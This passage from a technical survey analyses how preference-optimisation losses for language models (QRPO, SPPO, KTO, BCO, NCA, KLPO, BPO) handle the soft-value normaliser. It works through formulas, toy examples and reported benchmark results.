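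The correct target for a failure is −7.7. Over many groups of eight, the leave-one-out target averages −4.3 (standard deviation 4.1) with $\hat V$ and −1.0 (standard deviation 1.1) with the mean reward. Using the mean reward thus gives much less variance but more bias, and the root-mean-square distance from the correct target is larger, at 6.8 compared with 5.3 for $\hat V$.

Xu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the mean reward because they measure each method's error against its own ideal solution. For the mean reward, that solution has a log-ratio of −1.26 for failures, which is easy to estimate. Their theory and simulations show that the mean reward is more accurate by this measure when there are fewer than roughly $1/p$ samples. This shows that training with the mean reward is more predictable, but not that it comes closer to $\pi^*$.

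The weights in the first gradient step may be another reason for stability. In that step, each response's weight is its reward minus the value. With the leave-one-out mean, the success has weight 1 and the seven failures have −0.143 each, so the weights sum to zero. With the leave-one-out $\hat V$, the failures have −0.805 each and the sum is −4.6. This update mostly lowers the probabilities of the responses in the group, and where the lost probability goes depends on the network. The true $V^*$ would give a sum of −5.2, so a perfect estimate would not remove this downward pressure, and instability in training with $\hat V$ need not come from estimation error alone.

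### Experiments with the mean reward

Xu and colleagues trained two models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In each round, they generated 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and used them for 16 updates, so most updates were off-policy. They evaluated the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaging accuracy over 32 answers per problem. GSPO in the table is a variant of GRPO that clips the whole response's probability ratio instead of each token's. The on-policy baseline generates new responses for every update.

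| Method | $\beta$ | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 13.80 | 32.24 |
| GSPO | – | 13.75 | 43.96 |
| On-policy gradient | – | 18.49 | – |
| Mean reward | 0.005 | 19.58 | – |
| Mean reward | 0.01 | 17.55 | 42.55 |
| Mean reward | 0.02 | 19.58 | – |
| Mean reward | 0.1 | – | 44.01 |

The gains over GRPO, about 6 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger, are hard to dismiss as noise. The other differences are less convincing, because on the smaller model the middle value of $\beta$ scored 2 points below both its neighbours, which suggests that noise of this size is common. The mean-reward method therefore roughly matched the on-policy gradient, and it tied with GSPO on the larger model.

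Training with $\hat V$ in place of the mean reward was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger $\beta$. This is the most direct evidence against using the sample estimate. But Xu and colleagues did not test the group loss, which uses the same 16 responses and differs from their method only in also centring the log-ratios, so we can't tell whether the pull towards the reference helps or whether avoiding $\hat V$ was enough.

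It is also unclear how much the analysis of the exact solution explains. The experiments used rewards of −1 and 1, which are twice as far apart as the 0 and 1 in the formulas, so each $\beta$ in the table is equivalent to half that value in the formulas. For the smaller model, even the largest $\beta$ is equivalent to 0.01. At that value, on a prompt with a 10% success rate, the exact mean-reward solution would make each failure about 20,000 times less likely in one round. Training ran for 495 rounds, or 15 passes over the problems, so each round presumably stopped far short of that solution. The code also divides each response's squared error by its length, which changes the optimum unless $V=V^*$.

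### Sampling cost

Generating responses takes most of the time in this kind of training. In the runs on the smaller model, the on-policy gradient took 0.0569 milliseconds per token overall, of which generation took 0.0512. The mean-reward method took 0.0126 overall, because generating 8,192 responses at once keeps the hardware busy while the longest ones finish. The group loss could get most of this saving too, since it can also train on old responses for the same reason.

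Centring uses up one response's worth of information per group, because the deviations must add up to zero. That is half of the data with pairs and an eighth with groups of eight. For a fixed total number of responses, larger groups therefore give a less noisy loss for each response but cover fewer prompts. Larger groups are also more likely to contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 0.1, 18% of pairs contain both, compared with 57% of groups of eight.

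With eight stored samples and one new response on each of 15 passes, A*-PO generates 23 responses per prompt, while a method that samples a fresh group of eight on every pass generates 120. This saves the most time on agent tasks, where a single response can involve minutes of tool use, but A*-PO still has to generate the first eight. Zhang cites the amount of generation such groups require as a reason to look for methods that need only one response per prompt.

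## Avoiding the estimate with transformed rewards, constants and reference points

A sample estimate of $V^*(x)$ is unreliable because nobody knows in advance how the rewards for a prompt are distributed. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) transforms the reward so that its distribution, and therefore its normaliser, is known before training starts. Other methods replace $V^*(x)$ with a constant or a moving reference point.

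### A reward with a known normaliser

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, start from the observation that $Z$ depends on the responses only through their rewards. Grouping the terms of the sum by reward gives

$$Z(x)=\sum_r P_{\text{ref}}(r|x)\,e^{r/\beta},$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}(r|x)$ is the probability that a response from the reference policy earns reward $r$. This is the moment generating function of the reward, evaluated at $1/\beta$, and it has a known formula for many common distributions. If the rewards were normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, for example, $V^*$ would be $m+s^2/(2\beta)$.

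Real rewards need not follow any such distribution, so Matrenok and colleagues transform them. The quantile reward of a response is the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher:

$$r_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big).$$

If no two responses tie, the quantile rewards of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since 30% of the responses are in the bottom 30%, and so on. The normaliser is therefore

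$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big),$$

which is the same for every prompt, reference policy and reward model.

With $\beta=0.1$, $Z$ is 2,203 and $\beta\log Z$ is 0.770. The target log-ratio of a response is its quantile minus 0.770, divided by 0.1. Training therefore lowers the probability of every response below the 77th percentile. The median response should become about 15 times less likely, and the best response, with a log-ratio of 2.30, ten times more likely. For small $\beta$ the largest possible gain is always close to a factor of $1/\beta$, and the KL divergence of the optimal policy is close to $\log(1/\beta)-1$:

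| $\beta$ | $V^*$ | Reference responses that gain probability | Gain of the best response | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 23% | 10 times | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 4.6% | 100 times | 3.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 1,000 times | 5.91 |

Most responses sampled from the reference policy should therefore lose probability even when training goes well. Matrenok and colleagues observed this in their training runs. On a set of preference pairs, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. With $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratios of the preferred responses dipped and then became positive, while those of the rejected responses fell. With $\beta$ at 0.01 or below, the log-ratios of both fell.

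### The algorithm and its reference samples

QRPO knows the normaliser but has to estimate the quantiles. Before training, it samples $n$ responses to each prompt from the reference policy and stores their rewards. It also scores the training responses, which can come from any source. During training, the quantile $\hat r_q$ of a response is the fraction of the $n$ stored rewards that are no higher than its own, and the loss is the squared residual:

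$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat r_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2\right].$$

QRPO needs only one training response per prompt, but it also needs a reward function that can score new responses. It therefore can't use a log of thumbs-up labels unless someone first trains a reward model on them.

The published code drops the $-1$ from the formula for $Z$ and uses $\log\beta+1/\beta$ for $\log Z$. This makes almost no difference at $\beta=0.1$, but at $\beta=1$ the code would use a soft value of 1 instead of the correct 0.541.

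Matrenok and colleagues justify the transformation with a calculation of how noisy a direct estimate of $Z$ would be. If rewards are normal with standard deviation $s$, the estimate of $V^*$ from $n$ samples has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{e^{s^2/\beta^2}-1}$$

when $n$ is large. For standard normal rewards and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate requires around $e^{100}$ samples per prompt. They give this as about $10^{40}$ (it is closer to $10^{43}$).

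The number is so large mainly because $\beta=0.1$ is a very weak penalty for such rewards. The optimal policy would have a KL divergence of 50 from the reference policy, and its average reward would be ten standard deviations higher. The reference policy almost never produces a response that good. QRPO at the same $\beta$ has a KL divergence of only 1.30. Normal rewards give that divergence at $\beta=0.62$, where estimating $Z$ to within 10%, an error of 0.1 in the log-ratio, would take about 1,250 samples. For QRPO at $\beta=0.1$, estimating the quantile of a response near the 77th percentile with the same error in the log-ratio takes about 1,800 samples.

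So when the two objectives allow the policy to move equally far, quantiles are no easier to estimate than $V^*$. But their estimates are unbiased for any $n$, unlike the plug-in estimate of $V^*$. A squared loss is minimised at the average target, so the errors can average out over similar prompts.

### What the quantile objective changes

The quantile reward and the original reward have different optimal policies. In the three-response example, the quantiles of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.3 and 1. The gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and A, although the original rewards are evenly spaced. Raising C's reward from 2 to 100 would not change the quantiles. With $\beta=1$ and the exact normaliser for these three values, the optimal probabilities are 0.540, 0.196 and 0.264.

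The transformation also puts all prompts on the same scale, so a given $\beta$ has the same meaning for any reward model. But it removes information about how much the choice of answer matters for each prompt. If all the reference policy's answers to a question are about equally good, QRPO still makes the best one ten times more likely at $\beta=0.1$, even though the differences between them may be noise in the reward model.

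The quantile objective is closely related to best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the quantile, the optimal policy is exactly the best-of-$N$ policy with $N=1/\beta+1$. Matrenok and colleagues show that different increasing functions of the quantile give nearly the same policy when $\beta$ is small, provided they are finite and have a positive slope at 1. They therefore interpret QRPO's optimum as an approximation to best-of-$N$, with $N=11$ at $\beta=0.1$.

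One can apply any function $f$ to the quantile as long as the normaliser remains finite. The normaliser is then a one-dimensional integral,

$$Z_f=\int_0^1 e^{f(t)/\beta}\,dt,$$

which a computer can evaluate once before training. With $f(t)=\log t$ it is $\beta/(\beta+1)$. The inverse of the normal distribution function turns the quantiles into standard normal rewards, with $Z_f=e^{1/(2\beta^2)}$. This makes it possible to give large rewards more influence again. In preliminary experiments, $\log t$ did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

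As the policy improves, more of its responses score above everything the reference policy generated, and these responses all get a quantile of 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy after each round of training.

### Tied rewards

The formula for $Z$ assumes that rewards don't tie. Take the earlier prompt with rewards of 1 and 0 and a success rate of 10% under the reference policy. Every failure has a quantile of 0.9, because 90% of responses score no higher, and every success has a quantile of 1. At $\beta=0.1$ the correct soft value is

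$$0.1\log\big(0.9\,e^{9}+0.1\,e^{10}\big)=0.916.$$

Using 0.770 instead would give failures a target log-ratio of +1.3, so the loss would push 90% of the responses to become almost four times as likely. The target probabilities would add up to 4.3. Ties always make the value too low, because they raise the quantiles of the tied responses.

For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues give another version. It estimates the probability of each value from how often it occurs among the reference samples, then computes the quantiles and the normaliser from these estimates. The normaliser again differs between prompts and depends on a sample. They leave testing this version to future work.

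Even with the correct normaliser, quantile rewards weaken the training signal on hard prompts. Here, the rewards for success and failure differ by 0.1, which equals the success rate, compared with 1 under the original reward. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy succeeds 23% of the time under the quantile reward and 99.96% of the time under the original. A smaller $\beta$ would compensate on this prompt but make the updates on easy prompts more extreme.

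### Chat and programming results

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the response's length. They trained two models on two datasets: UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air, whose responses come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each method had nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ in each of six settings, which varied the source of the responses and whether supervised fine-tuning came first. A reward model called ArmoRM supplied the scores, and a validation set decided which checkpoint to report. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

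| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO has the highest or joint highest score in every row, but its lead is small in three of them. The design is unusually fair because it gives every method the same tuning budget.

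The programming task used about 2,600 LeetCode problems, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The starting model, a supervised fine-tuned Llama 8B, generated 20 solutions to each problem, grouped into ten pairs for the pairwise methods. On held-out problems, the average fraction of tests passed was 32.7% for QRPO, 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO, compared with 20.9% for the starting model. Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's advantage over DPO to the information lost in converting scores to preferences. That can't be the whole explanation, because REBEL keeps the score differences and still did worse than DPO.

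The lead of 2.5 points over DPO is also uncertain. The reported errors, 1.0 for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO, come from sampling answers repeatedly from the same trained model. They don't include variation between training runs, and the final test set had only about 110 problems. Each solution was run on 20 to 100 tests, and Matrenok and colleagues treat the results as a continuous reward, although solutions that pass every test or none still tie.

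These results don't show how much the exact normaliser helped. QRPO used one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one sample, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1. The best chat results came from $\beta=0.0003$, where a quantile of 0 gives a target log-ratio of about −3,300. Training presumably stops far short of that target, so a moderate error in $\log Z$ would hardly change the gradient.

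More reference samples helped when the training responses came from the reference policy. When the responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference samples were nearly as good as many, because most of the responses scored above the reference samples. Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO and KTO, so the experiments don't compare QRPO with other losses on single responses.

### SPPO's constant

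Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) uses one fixed number for the soft value. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates several responses to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each response would beat another response from $\pi_t$. This win rate, $g(x,y)$, serves as the reward, and $\pi_t$ is the reference policy for the round. The squared residual should contain the soft value of the win rates, but SPPO puts one half there:

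$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(g(x,y)-\tfrac12-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^2\right].$$

SPPO's constant of one half is exactly the mean reward on every prompt, because two responses drawn from the same policy are equally likely to beat each other, so their win rates average 0.5. SPPO is therefore a version of the mean-reward method that doesn't require estimating the mean. For large $\beta$, the constant is below $V^*$ by about the variance of the win rates divided by $2\beta$.

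With the toy win rates from the IPO example (0.523, 0.308 and 0.730), the constant is accurate at $\beta=1$ and poor at small $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | $V^*$ of the win rates | Error of the constant, in log-ratio units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.714 | 21 |

Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that each comparison is equally likely to go either way. With many opponents, every response then wins half the time, and the soft value is one half. But then no response is better than another, so there is nothing to learn. At the opposite extreme, the judge always prefers the response with the higher score. A response's win rate is then its quantile, and the correct soft value is QRPO's, 0.770 at $\beta=0.1$.

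Like other mean rewards, the constant one half works best when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the win rates, and makes the policy move less than it should when $\beta$ is small. SPPO reduces this error by sampling responses from $\pi_t$, so the constant causes no bias at the start of each round.

### KTO's loss and reference point

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, without a reward model or new responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people perceive outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and are more sensitive to losses.

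Write $\ell$ for the log-ratio of a response and $z_0$ for the reference point, which Ethayarajh and colleagues define as the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on the prompt. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell-z_0)\big)&\text{for a thumbs-up,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\ell)\big)&\text{for a thumbs-down.}\end{cases}$$

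The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of desirable and undesirable responses, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies. With $u=\beta(\ell-z_0)$, the gradient for one example is

$$\mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x),$$

with a minus sign for a thumbs-up and a plus sign for a thumbs-down. The code treats $z_0$ as a constant and does not differentiate it. The factor $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ is 0.25 at $u=0$ and fades towards zero on both sides. KTO therefore learns little from a response that is far from the reference point, even if the model has it on the wrong side. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful when the label is a mistake, but they warn that it can also make the model ignore hard examples.

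At the optimum of the KL-penalised problem, the reference point removes the normaliser. The implicit reward, $\beta\ell$, is then $r(x,y)-V^*(x)$. Averaging it over responses from $\pi^*$ gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]-V^*(x).$$

Subtracting this average from the implicit reward leaves

$$\beta\big(\ell-z_0\big)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big].$$

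$V^*$ appears in both the implicit reward and the divergence, so it cancels when the divergence is subtracted. In the toy case with $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.143, −1.143 and 0.857, and the divergence is 0.232. Subtracting it gives −0.375, −1.375 and 0.625, which are the original rewards minus the optimal policy's average reward of 1.375. This works like group centring, with all of the policy's own responses as the group.

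### What KTO optimises

Cancelling the normaliser does not make $\pi^*$ the minimiser of the loss. Suppose a fraction $p$ of users approve of a response and $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$. Its average loss is then $-(2p-1)\,\sigma(u)$ plus a constant. If $p$ is above one half, a higher $u$ always lowers the loss, whether 51% or 99% of users approve. Unlike in DRO, these labels therefore give the log-ratio no finite target, and it is limited only by the shrinking gradient and the competition between responses for probability.

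Ethayarajh and colleagues present a related property of KTO as a strength. If raters disagree about two responses and the reference policy strongly favours the less popular one, DPO's optimal policy can give that response the higher probability, whereas a KTO update with equal weights raises the relative probability of the more popular one. But DPO's result is correct for the KL-penalised objective, which balances the raters' preferences against staying near the reference.

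A comparison with DRO also shows which constant KTO uses at the start of training. The policy then equals the reference, so $\ell$, $z_0$ and $u$ are all zero. A thumbs-up pushes the log-probability up in proportion to $\lambda_D$, and a thumbs-down pushes it down in proportion to $\lambda_U$. With rewards of 1 and 0, DRO's pushes are proportional to $1-V(x)$ and $V(x)$. KTO's first step is therefore a DRO step, up to scale, with

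$$V=\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}$$

for every prompt, which is one half by default.

This gives a second interpretation of the advice on setting the weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_Dn_D/(\lambda_Un_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. At 1, the implied $V$ is exactly the fraction of thumbs-up labels in the dataset. At 1.5 it is somewhat lower, which adds some imitation of the data. The class weights partly replace the normaliser, but only for the dataset as a whole. So if the responses do not come from the reference policy, the first updates favour responses to easy prompts, as they do with any value shared across prompts.

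### Estimating the reference point from a batch

Computing $z_0$ as defined would require sampling responses from the current policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead reuse the responses in the microbatch, the group of $m$ examples that a device processes at once. They pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero:

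$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log\frac{\pi(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\right),$$

where the last prompt gets the first response. All the examples in the microbatch share this value. A microbatch needs at least two examples, since a single prompt would be paired with its own response.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* estimates the divergence from mismatched prompts and responses. It avoids the matching responses because people often chose these as especially good or bad examples, so their log-ratios are unusually large. The paper acknowledges that the estimate is biased, but argues that a person's reference point would be biased too, because people give too much weight to outputs they have judged recently. This analogy with human judgement doesn't show that the estimate is close to the divergence on any prompt. The mismatched responses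 come from the dataset, not the policy, and don't answer the prompts they are paired with.

Even an exact average of the divergences over the batch would not guarantee that $V^*$ cancels. With a shared $z_0$, the equation at the optimum becomes

$$\beta(\ell-z_0)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}[r(x,y')]+\beta\big(\mathrm{KL}_x-z_0\big),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_x$ is the optimal policy's divergence on this prompt. Take two prompts with success rates of 90% and 10% under the reference policy, rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.1$. The divergences are 0.105 and 2.298, with an average of 1.202. A correct response should end up almost exactly at the reference point on both prompts, because the optimal policy nearly always succeeds. With the shared value, $u$ is −0.11 on the easy prompt and +0.11 on the hard one.

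This error barely changes the gradient, whose weight falls from 0.250 to 0.249. The reference point affects the size of an update but never its direction, so errors in $z_0$ do far less harm in KTO than errors in $V$ do in DRO. A larger error does matter, though. If $u$ is 2 when it should be 0, the weight drops to 0.105.

### The dispute over KTO's constant

Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same partition function for every prompt in a batch, and say that this biases it towards suboptimal policies. The objection does not apply to KTO as defined, which has a separate divergence for each prompt. It is more accurate for the practical version, but there the prompts need to share the same divergence, which can be equal even when $V^*$ is not. For example, two prompts have the same divergence but different $V^*$ if they differ only in that all the rewards on one are 5 higher.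 The objection applies more to the class weights, because they imply one value for all prompts at the start of training.

Ethayarajh and colleagues justify leaving out $Z$ on the grounds that the implicit reward differs from the true reward only by a shift for each prompt, which doesn't change the optimal policy. But a loss on single responses can still depend on that shift. One of their theorems shows that if $z_0$ stays fixed, adding a constant to a prompt's rewards changes how the value function scores its responses. If $z_0$ moved with the average reward, the constant would cancel.

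They also give an intuitive reason for the reference point. If the model raises the probability of a desirable response in a crude way, the KL divergence rises too and the loss does not improve, so the model has to learn what makes the response desirable. But without a gradient through $z_0$, the loss can't directly discourage a rise in the divergence. A higher $z_0$ only keeps desirable examples from saturating, so they continue to contribute to training.

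An ablation measured the effect of the reference point on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. The last column averages six benchmarks, including GSM8K and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Method | GSM8K | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 39.9 |
| KTO, $z_0=0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 38.1 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 39.7 |

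The reference point helped, but KTO stayed ahead of DPO without it, so most of its advantage here must come from other parts of the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that if the reference model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses, one can set $z_0$ to zero to save computation, because the estimate quickly approaches zero anyway. Otherwise, they consider the estimate necessary.

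The last row is the most relevant to logs of user ratings, since KTO lost little when trained on only one response per prompt. In a second test, on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, this version of KTO beat the dataset's own answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, although KTO used 72% less data. The margins of error, nearly 4 points each, overlap. In both tests the labels came from preference pairs, with the winner marked desirable and the loser undesirable. Each label therefore depends on a comparison with another response to the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts affect these labels less than they would affect real thumbs-up labels.

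Other comparisons are less favourable to KTO. DRO-V beat it on small T5 models, and Matrenok and colleagues cite a study in which it did worse than DPO and SimPO. Still, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) builds on KTO for models that don't generate text from left to right, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for code.

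### Two classifiers

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name, also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. It trains the implicit reward to predict the label, with a threshold $\delta$:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\ell-\delta)\ \text{ for a thumbs-up},\qquad -\log\sigma(\delta-\beta\ell)\ \text{ for a thumbs-down}.$$

For a good and a bad response to the same prompt, the sum of these two losses is at least as large as the DPO loss for any $\delta$. This follows from the inequality $\sigma(a)\sigma(b)\le\sigma(a+b)$, because $\delta$ cancels in $a+b$. The bound is tightest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two implicit rewards. If the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, the DPO loss is 0.313, and the BCO loss is 0.948 with $\delta=0$ but 1.780 with $\delta=2$. BCO therefore sets $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average implicit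 rewards of the approved and rejected responses.

The threshold $\delta$ serves as the constant. If the classifier predicts every approval rate exactly, $\beta\ell$ equals the log-odds of approval plus $\delta$. This is the equation for the optimal policy, with the log-odds as the reward and $-\delta$ as the soft value $V^*$. Since all prompts share one threshold, it can be correct for all of them only if they have the same $V^*$.

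Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) uses scored responses. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. The idea is to train a classifier to tell responses of the optimal policy from responses of the reference policy. Nobody can sample from the optimal policy, so NCA takes $K$ responses from the reference and gives each a weight $w_i$, its share of the total of $e^{r/\beta}$ in the group. With the log-ratio as the classifier's score, the basic loss is

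$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(\ell_i)+\tfrac1K\log\sigma(-\ell_i)\Big].$$

For a single group, setting the derivative with respect to $\ell_i$ to zero gives

$$\ell_i=\log(Kw_i)=\frac{r_i}{\beta}-\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r_j/\beta}\Big).$$

The last term is the plug-in estimate of $\log Z$, so NCA still uses the estimate, as part of its weights. Chen, He and colleagues report that NCA prevents the preferred responses from losing probability as they do under DPO, which is consistent with NCA having a target for each response. However, NCA shares the weaknesses of the plug-in estimate. If every response in a group fails, or if the group has only one response, every target log-ratio is zero and the loss only trains the policy to stay at the reference model.

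## Normalising token by token when each prompt has one response

An agent that repairs code or searches the web alternates between writing text and calling tools, and a single attempt at a task can take minutes or hours. Group methods often generate sixteen attempts per prompt, which multiplies the machine time needed. Training systems for agents also tend to run asynchronously, with some machines generating from the last checkpoint they received while others train on each attempt as it arrives.

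Training on a response written by an older checkpoint involves two policies. The *trainer*, $\pi$, is the current model, and the *sampler*, $\mu$, is the older checkpoint. Their probabilities would differ even with identical weights, because fast text-generation software often uses lower numerical precision than training software. A squared residual for whole responses requires a soft value for each combination of prompt and sampler, and one response isn't enough to determine it. KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), which Zhang proposed in September 2026 and revised in October, normalises at each token instead.

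### Minimising over the unknown constant

The normaliser of a whole response sums over every text the model could write. At one position, the sum is only over the tokens in the vocabulary (about 152,000 for the Qwen3 models), and the model already computes a probability for each of them, so the sum is feasible. But this normaliser also depends on how good each token would have been, and a single response gives no information about the tokens that the sampler didn't choose.

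KLPO removes this unknown with a derivation that applies to any set of outcomes $z$, whether whole responses or next tokens, and any signal $f(z)$ that measures how good they are. It starts by anchoring the KL penalty at the sampler, so no separate reference model is necessary:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[f(z)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

The solution has the usual form, $\beta\log(\pi^*(z)/\mu(z))=f(z)-c$, with $c=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}[e^{f(z)/\beta}]$. KLPO squares the residual, $f(z)-c-\beta\log(\pi(z)/\mu(z))$, and averages the square over what the sampler generated. The sampler's probability enters only through a logarithm, so there is no importance ratio to clip. A token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1 has an importance ratio of 100 but a log-ratio of only 4.6.

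Finally, KLPO treats $c$ as a free number and minimises the loss over it. As in DRO, the best value is the average of the signal minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The average log-ratio under the sampler is $-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, so

$$c=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}[f(z)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

This replaces the average of an exponential with an ordinary average and a divergence between two known policies. The replacement equals the true constant at $\pi^*$, so it doesn't change the optimum.

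For a whole response, $f$ is the reward, and the formula requires the prompt's mean reward and a KL divergence over all possible responses. Estimating both from the one response available makes that response's residual zero under every policy.

### Why advantages remove the mean

For single tokens, the signal is the *advantage*. Let $\bar r(s)$ be the average final reward when the sampler completes the text $s$. (Reinforcement learning calls this the value of $s$. It is an ordinary average, unlike the soft value.) The advantage of a token $a$ is the change in this average when $a$ is the next token:

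$$A(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)-\bar r(s).$$

Since $\bar r(s)$ is itself the average of $\bar r(s,a)$ over the sampler's next tokens, the advantages average to zero at every position. The mean signal therefore disappears from the constant, which becomes

$$c(s)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big).$$

Computing it takes only two lists of next-token probabilities.

The three-response example can show this if its responses have more than one step. Suppose the model first writes "yes" or "no". "Yes" ends the response and gives A, while after "no" a second token decides between B and C. With the reference as the sampler and $\beta=1$, the probabilities that make every token's residual zero are in the last column:

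| Text so far | Next token | $\mu$ | Average reward after it | Advantage | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "yes" (A) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.550 |
| Prompt | "no" | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.450 |
| "no" | B | 0.6 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.169 |
| "no" | C | 0.4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.831 |

The residual still contains the advantage. Estimating it usually means training a *critic*, a second network that predicts $\bar r(s)$ for every partial text. The critic takes memory and can be inaccurate on reasoning tasks. KLPO replaces it with the final reward, drawing on two other papers from September 2026.

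### Bellman Policy Optimization

The advantages along a response add up to its reward minus the prompt's mean reward. For response C in the example, they are −0.1 and 1.2, which add up to $2-0.9=1.1$. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, use this to combine the token conditions into one equation per response:

$$r(x,y)-\bar r(x)=\beta\sum_t\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right].$$

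Song and colleagues prove that one equation per response is enough to determine every token's probability, because errors at different positions cannot cancel in every response. Under any policy, each token's residual averages to zero over the sampler's choices at that position. Suppose the residuals sum to zero for every response. Averaging that sum over all the ways of completing a given partial text removes the later residuals, so the residuals up to that point must also sum to zero. This holds for every partial text, so every token's residual is zero.

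The algorithm they tested, BPO, is a rougher version of this. It estimates $\bar r(x)$ from 16 responses per prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. It also keeps the residual at its starting value, where the log-ratios are zero, so the update doesn't weaken as the policy approaches the target. And it replaces the KL divergence with a binary one, which distinguishes only between the chosen token and all the others. Apart from clipping, each token's gradient then has the weight

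$$\frac{1+\epsilon-\mu(a_t|s_t)}{1+\epsilon-\pi(a_t|s_t)},\qquad\epsilon=0.1,$$

in place of an importance ratio. For a rare token that rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the weight is 1.01 and the importance ratio is 10. For a common token that rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the weight is 1.82 and the importance ratio is 1.1.

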